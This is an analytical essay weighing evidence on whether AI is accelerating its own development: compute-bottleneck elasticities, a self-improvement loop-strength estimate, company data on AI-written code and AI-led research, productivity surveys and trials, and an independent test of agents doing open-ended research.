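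Thorstad's third argument is that a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If a programmer eliminates nine-tenths of a program's running time but can't reduce the rest, the program becomes only ten times faster. Thorstad concludes that a single hard-to-improve bottleneck is enough to slow recursive self-improvement.

He is right about the arithmetic, but research could speed up a great deal before it reached such a limit. At ten times the current speed, a year's progress would take about five weeks. How much the bottleneck slows research therefore matters as much as whether there is one.

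For AI research, the most likely bottleneck is computing power for experiments. An idea for training a better model is of little use until someone tests it, and a test may need thousands of chips. Artificial researchers could produce huge numbers of ideas and then have to wait for chips to test them. How much this would slow them depends on how far extra thought can replace extra experiments, which economists express as an elasticity of substitution. Researchers who are short of computing power can make up for it fairly well if the elasticity is above 1, for instance by designing smaller experiments or choosing them more carefully, but not if it is below 1.

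This figure makes a large difference. Suppose researchers and computing power matter equally at the start, and the number of researchers then rises a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, the effective amount of research rises about thirtyfold. With 0.9, it rises between seven and eight times. With 0.5, it almost doubles, and however many researchers were added, it would never rise past double its starting level.

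Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the conditions for a runaway on a fixed stock of chips. If the elasticity is above 1, the usual condition applies: r must be greater than 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the compute bottleneck eventually stops the runaway unless progress in software makes further progress easier. If it did, human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

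This result is about the long run, and the short run can look quite different. In the example above, with an elasticity of 0.9, research would have a ceiling, but it would be 512 times the starting level.

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure the elasticity by looking at how computing per employee changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They did the calculation in two ways. One gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would permit a software runaway. The other gave −0.10, which would rule one out. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate was indistinguishable from zero.

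The two calculations use the same history but treat computing differently. In both, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing and a shrinking share on staff. The first calculation counts raw computing power, which became much cheaper. If something's price falls and its share of the budget still rises, the buyer is using it in place of something else. So computing and researchers seem able to replace each other.

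The second calculation counts experiments on models close in size to the best current ones. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though a unit of computing became cheaper. Developers evidently couldn't do without these experiments, because they spent a growing share of their budgets on them as the price rose. So experiments and researchers don't seem to be good substitutes for each other.

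Which calculation is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Neither is strong evidence, partly because there are only 27 data points, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing a company used for training, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They admit that this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two quantities in the second calculation.

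A later estimate from Epoch AI, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is very different and suggests that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. The two figures may not define an experiment in the same way. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the calculations if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a large change over the years could invalidate the second calculation.

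Eth and Davidson had foreseen the objection about experiments. In Forethought's summary of their paper, they reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for both experiments and training runs. As the software improved, the same chips could run more experiments, and training a new model, which now takes months, could take less time.

The reply works if researchers mainly need to repeat experiments of a fixed kind. It is weaker if they have to test each idea on the largest models they can train, because a full-sized run on the same chips takes as much computing power as before, even if it produces a better model. In that case artificial researchers would need to get better at predicting the results of large runs from small tests. If they could learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand tests with the computing power now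 needed for one. Whitfill and Wu allowed for this kind of extrapolation but assumed that AI would be no better at it than people are.

### Limits on chips and on intelligence

Thorstad's fourth argument is about physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if too much current passes through them, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect slower progress in hardware, but they have little bearing on a runaway that comes from software, which would use existing chips. Today's computers are also far from the physical limits on computing in general. Hutter thought that physics would probably prevent a literal singularity, but that the world could change beyond recognition before computers reached those limits.

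Software has limits of its own. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. If these programs already use half of the chip's capacity, improving them can at most double the speed. Other methods have had far more room to improve. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing needed to match the language model GPT-2 on a basic measure of prediction by a factor of 700. That is more than nine doublings of efficiency, and nobody knows how many more are possible.

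The fifth argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, people used exponentially more computing power over time, while performance improved linearly at best. He adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and that few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

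Whether improvement appears to speed up or slow down depends largely on the scale used to measure it. In chess, every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Points on the Epoch Capabilities Index work similarly. Thorstad invited believers in the singularity to find a plausible measure that rises exponentially. METR's time horizons, which appeared the following year, are one candidate, though they cover only software tasks.

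Still, the argument shows a real gap in the simple model, in which software twice as good does twice as much research. That is reasonable if "twice as good" means that a company can run twice as many copies of its AI, but it is a guess if it means that the AI is more capable. Replacing the guess with evidence requires data on how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves by a given amount.

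### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, built their calculation around that question. They call progress self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding it up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. To find out whether it is, they multiply three numbers:

strength of the loop = returns to research × extra research from more capable AI × extra capability from better software

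Each number is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one on the next pass through the loop, and if it is below 1, to a smaller one.

They set the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate that multiplying the computing behind a model by 2.7 raises its score by about 6.5 points. They assume that making computing 2.7 times as effective through better software raises the score by the same amount. The score therefore rises in a straight line while computing grows exponentially, which is Thorstad's fifth argument in another form. A runaway can still happen if each point adds enough to research.

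With these two figures, the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent (1 ÷ 6.5). They give the example of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have reached the threshold if the newer model had let it do 15 per cent more research than the older one.

There is very little evidence about the true figure. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from the sixteen points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that period, and that by the end it gave them the fourfold productivity gain Anthropic's staff had reported in a survey. That is a gain of about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

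At that rate, the loop has a strength of a little under 0.6. If AI improved its own software by 10 per cent, the extra research from the better models would add a further gain of about 5.5 per cent, then about 3 per cent, and so on. AI would be adding to its own progress, but the further gains from any one improvement would shrink towards zero.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, because people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the gain to research, since engineers' labour is only one of its inputs. If the real gain were twofold, it would work out at about 4 per cent per point. Both corrections make a self-sustaining loop less likely.

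Other uncertainties work in the opposite direction. If the returns to research were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold would fall from 15 per cent a point to about 8 per cent, and the reported fourfold gain would be just enough to reach it. Estimates of yearly growth in software efficiency range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. If research inputs triple every year, those extremes imply returns of about 0.4 and 2.1.

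The average also doesn't show any change over the period. Cunningham and colleagues think that each point adds more to research than it used to, and observe that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If, for illustration, the first eight of the sixteen points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each recent point would have added about 19 per cent, which is over the threshold. Measurements of what AI now contributes inside the laboratories are therefore more informative than an average that goes back to early 2025.

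Crossing the threshold might bring only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall by only half, and further progress would depend on people improving the other. They also think that a self-improvement loop confined to tasks where a computer can check the answer could continue for some time with little effect on the wider economy.

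The calculation also leaves out the financial feedback loop, in which revenue from better models pays for more chips, data and experiments. This loop could sustain an acceleration that software improvements alone could not. Cunningham and colleagues would need five more elasticities to include it, most of them poorly known, and they expect it to work more slowly than the software loop.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents another model, in which observers might miss the point when the self-improvement loop begins to amplify itself. This can happen before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can also be very fast without any amplification. Companies can amplify one another's progress by sharing improvements, even if no company's loop would amplify itself alone. A laboratory could therefore be part of a runaway even if it measured only its own loop and found it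 too weak to cause one.

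## What AI's contribution to AI research shows so far

The loop calculation by Cunningham and colleagues depends heavily on how much more research a company gets done when its AI improves. Anthropic and OpenAI have published a good deal about this since June 2026, and a few outsiders have run their own tests or examined a company's data. Most of the companies' figures describe how much work AI does, which is easier to measure than how much faster AI improves as a result.

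### Code and experiments at Anthropic

By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic published this figure in June in *When AI builds itself*. The figure counts lines that went into production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. It is conservative, because the tracing has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

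The share of code lines written by AI doesn't measure how much those lines matter or how much time they saved people. Two hundred lines of routine code count two hundred times as much as one line that fixes a training method, and some of the work would not have been done without AI. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that people would otherwise have left undone, so the fixes made its software more reliable but didn't save four years of work.

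The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold result as a speed-up in real training, because it depends on how much the starting code can be improved. But every model gets the same code, so the comparison between models is fair, and it shows a very large gain in under a year.

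In another experiment, a team of Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

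In both tests the agents were trying to improve a numerical score. Anthropic also tried to measure judgement, the part of research it thinks people still do better. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whose next step was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's step above the researcher's 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time.

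Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher went wrong. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. On those figures, a model would win most of the comparisons only if the researcher went wrong in more than two-thirds of decisions. The improvement between models is evidence of better judgement, at least as Claude judges it, but the 64 per cent doesn't mean that Claude makes better decisions than Anthropic's researchers.

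### The 26 per cent and the research intern

In September Anthropic tried to measure the whole research process. Its R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached this level for 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, but was not fully autonomous for any of it.

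Anthropic itself measured how much of its AI R&D work Claude leads, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. A model that overrates the work of other copies of itself would inflate the figure.

In the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But Claude's share of the work can rise without research getting faster. Suppose people complete 100 tasks a month, and Claude then leads 35 extra tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. If each task counts equally, Claude leads 26 per cent of the total, even though the original 100 tasks take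 as long as before.

Eleven days earlier, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system or release it.

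OpenAI based much of its evidence on records of how its staff use coding agents. By the middle of August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so this is equivalent to about one agent per person, running day and night. The figure includes time agents spend on dead ends. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes it as a measure of how much work OpenAI delegates to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace.

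OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, excluding tasks whose outcome was uncertain. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the successes needed someone to step in at least once. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown a great deal, which could explain part of the increase. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning.

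### The limit set by the remaining work

Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is also a reason to doubt that research will speed up greatly just because AI does a large share of the work. A research project might take 50 working days, with 40 spent on programming and running experiments and 10 on choosing the question and interpreting the results. If AI did the programming and experiments instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so automating 80 per cent of the work would make it only five times as fast.

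Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If AI takes over a fraction f of the work and does it s times as fast as people did, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the work AI takes over | Speed-up if AI's share takes no time | Speed-up if AI does its share four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 3.9 |

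Anthropic's figure of 80 per cent is a share of code, and programming is only part of research. If a researcher spent 40 per cent of their working hours programming, and Claude did four-fifths of that work without taking up any of the researcher's time, the researcher would save 32 per cent of their hours and work about one and a half times as fast.

The remaining work can also grow. If the researcher in the example needs 15 days instead of 10, because there is more code to check and more results to interpret, the gain falls from five times to 3.3 times. Anthropic, for example, reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. The company has also produced more ideas and tools than it can pursue.

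But the limit depends on the share of work that people keep, which can change. Cutting that share from 20 per cent to 10 doubles the maximum speed, and so does cutting it from 2 per cent to 1. The last few tasks left to people therefore matter far more than the first ones automated. A sceptic who relies on Amdahl's law needs a reason to think that people will keep some of them.

Anthropic argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions, because people could spend most of their time on that small part of the work. This conclusion is too strong. If choosing directions is 5 per cent of the work and always stays with people, research could become at most twenty times as fast. Once the other 95 per cent took no time, better AI would speed up research further only if it helped people to choose.

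### What researchers think they gain

Another way to measure the gain is to ask the people doing the work. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that with Mythos Preview they produced about four times as much on their usual kinds of project as they would have without any AI. Cunningham and colleagues used this figure but thought it very likely too high. Anthropic also expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

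Before Anthropic gave these details, the safety group Redwood Research had complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that outsiders could not tell what the company meant by a fourfold gain or how firmly it believed the claim. Redwood still thought careful surveys were one of the best ways to measure how much AI speeds up work inside AI companies, especially when the models are not public.

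A randomised trial that METR published in 2025 gives good grounds for distrusting such estimates. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with AI.

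That result is now out of date, because the tools date from early 2025. In a follow-up METR reported in February 2026, programmers who had taken part in the first trial needed about 18 per cent less time with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because many programmers had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed some of the work on which AI helps most. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it, which makes its usefulness harder to measure.

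The finding about self-deception has held up better than the finding about speed. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of a risk report that Anthropic published in February, METR cited its research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys, which may exaggerate AI's contribution. It also objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI research could speed up a great deal before it was fully automated, and so may play down AI's dangers.

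### Research questions without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct independent test so far of AI as a researcher. The team wanted tasks in which the agents had no score to improve and could not find the answer online, so it gave them the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Researchers who had written those papers then graded what the agents wrote. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

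One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a certain type of model is given data that no longer resembles the data it learned from. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further money for chips, access to the open web, and AI reviewers to criticise its drafts.

The agents did the engineering without human help, except with a fault in the software that ran them. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nine out of eleven wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not fix.

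The research was much worse. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The reviewers said the agents' first hypotheses were sensible and resembled the reviewers' own early ideas. But the agents tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped them when the tests failed, and never started again with a different approach. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that what it had failed to find did not exist, which a reviewer described as "proof by example".

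The agents' own AI reviewer, which saw only the finished draft, never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The failure has several other possible explanations. The software that ran the agents might have caused it, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. That agent made better use of real data, but it also produced nothing new, and it spent its whole budget in just over two days. The reviewers may have been harsh, because they knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents also had only six days to do work that had taken the reviewers months, and a capable person new to the subject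 might have failed in that time too.

The sample is very small, and some of the team's leading members, including Narayanan and Kapoor, are known for doubting that a runaway is near. The team disclosed this and released the reviews and much of the other evidence. It could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

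Even so, it is a better test of open-ended research than getting an AI-written paper past anonymous reviewers. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many papers and mention only those that were accepted.

The results fit Anthropic's own description quite well. The company says Claude can match or beat skilled people at a well-specified experiment, while people are still better at choosing problems and recognising dead ends. Both sides therefore roughly agree on what AI can do, but disagree about how much people's remaining advantage matters. Anthropic argues that great new ideas are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they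 don't know how much of the work at the leading companies is open-ended. If most of it consists of improving known scores, agents that fail at original papers could still speed it up greatly.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to master the rest of AI research soon. He compares the field with mathematics, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and by his account they have since solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. He thinks great persistence yields many easy discoveries in both fields. But a computer can check a proof, whereas Kirgis and colleagues set questions where part of the task was deciding what would count as a good answer.

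### Whether progress itself has sped up

All of this evidence is indirect, because it concerns the work that goes into AI, not how fast AI improves. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report published with the model in September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained, AI-driven doubling in the pace of AI progress. By then Claude had been writing most of the company's code for months.

The same month, Ramez Naam, who had argued against the singularity years earlier, published *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the longest recent sceptical case. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, but estimates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is self-sustaining, compared with a little under 0.6 in the rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues. After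 all the feedback, a 10 per cent improvement would become a total gain of about 11 to 12.5 per cent on Naam's estimate and a little over 20 per cent on theirs.

Noahpinion, which published Naam's essay, summarises his reasons: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, each gain in ability yields a smaller increase in speed, further progress takes exponentially more money and computing, and AI's overall rate of progress shows no sign of rising. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

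Naam's follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, considers whether enormous numbers of AI agents could make up for their weakness as researchers. He concluded from the available experiments that extra agents solve many problems faster but add much less when a problem is hard, and that the gains shrink very quickly. Anthropic's own figures suggest something similar. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, while the leading companies employ thousands of people. If each agent had been as productive as a human researcher, one would expect a much larger effect than anyone has reported.

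The strongest evidence on the other side appeared in the autumn, when METR reported on Anthropic's progress from inside the company. According to Noahpinion, METR found that Anthropic's AI had begun to improve faster in late 2025, and was confident that this was not caused by faster growth in the computing power used for training. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent.

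This is the kind of evidence sceptics had asked for, because an outside group looked at the pace of progress itself and tested a rival explanation. But METR describes the 80 per cent as a guess, and it relied partly on data that nobody else can see. It also measured progress on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The public index, which follows the best model from any company, rose in a straight line over the same period. Both results could be right if Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, which can happen without the whole field moving faster.

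Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, reports that Anthropic has since acknowledged that its current pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. If this is right, and METR's guess applies to the whole increase, AI would account for four-fifths of the extra pace. Progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than twice as fast, so AI would have multiplied the pace by about 1.7. That is still short of the twofold effect sought in the system card. By Amdahl's law, a company would get the same speed-up by automating 40 per cent of its work, if the automated work took no time.

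Woodhouse concludes that a doubled pace would largely meet Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement. If so, the definition requires far less than a model that builds its successor with no human involvement, which Amodei wants the law to prevent.

Some people changed their forecasts sharply after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger TheZvi agreed with moving to earlier dates but worried that some people were going too far. He also asked why anyone had needed METR to confirm what the companies had been saying for months. A sceptic can reasonably answer that an independent check is worth more than another company statement, even when the two agree.

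Believers can now fairly claim that AI does a large and fast-growing share of the work of building AI, and that it has probably sped up at least one leading company's progress. Sceptics can fairly reply that the companies' largest numbers measure activity, that agents have failed the best independent test of open-ended research, and that nobody has shown that each speed-up leads to a bigger one. A single doubling of the pace fits both views. A company that automates half of its research at no cost doubles its speed once. To double it again, it has to automate half of the remaining work, which is made up of the tasks AI was worst at.
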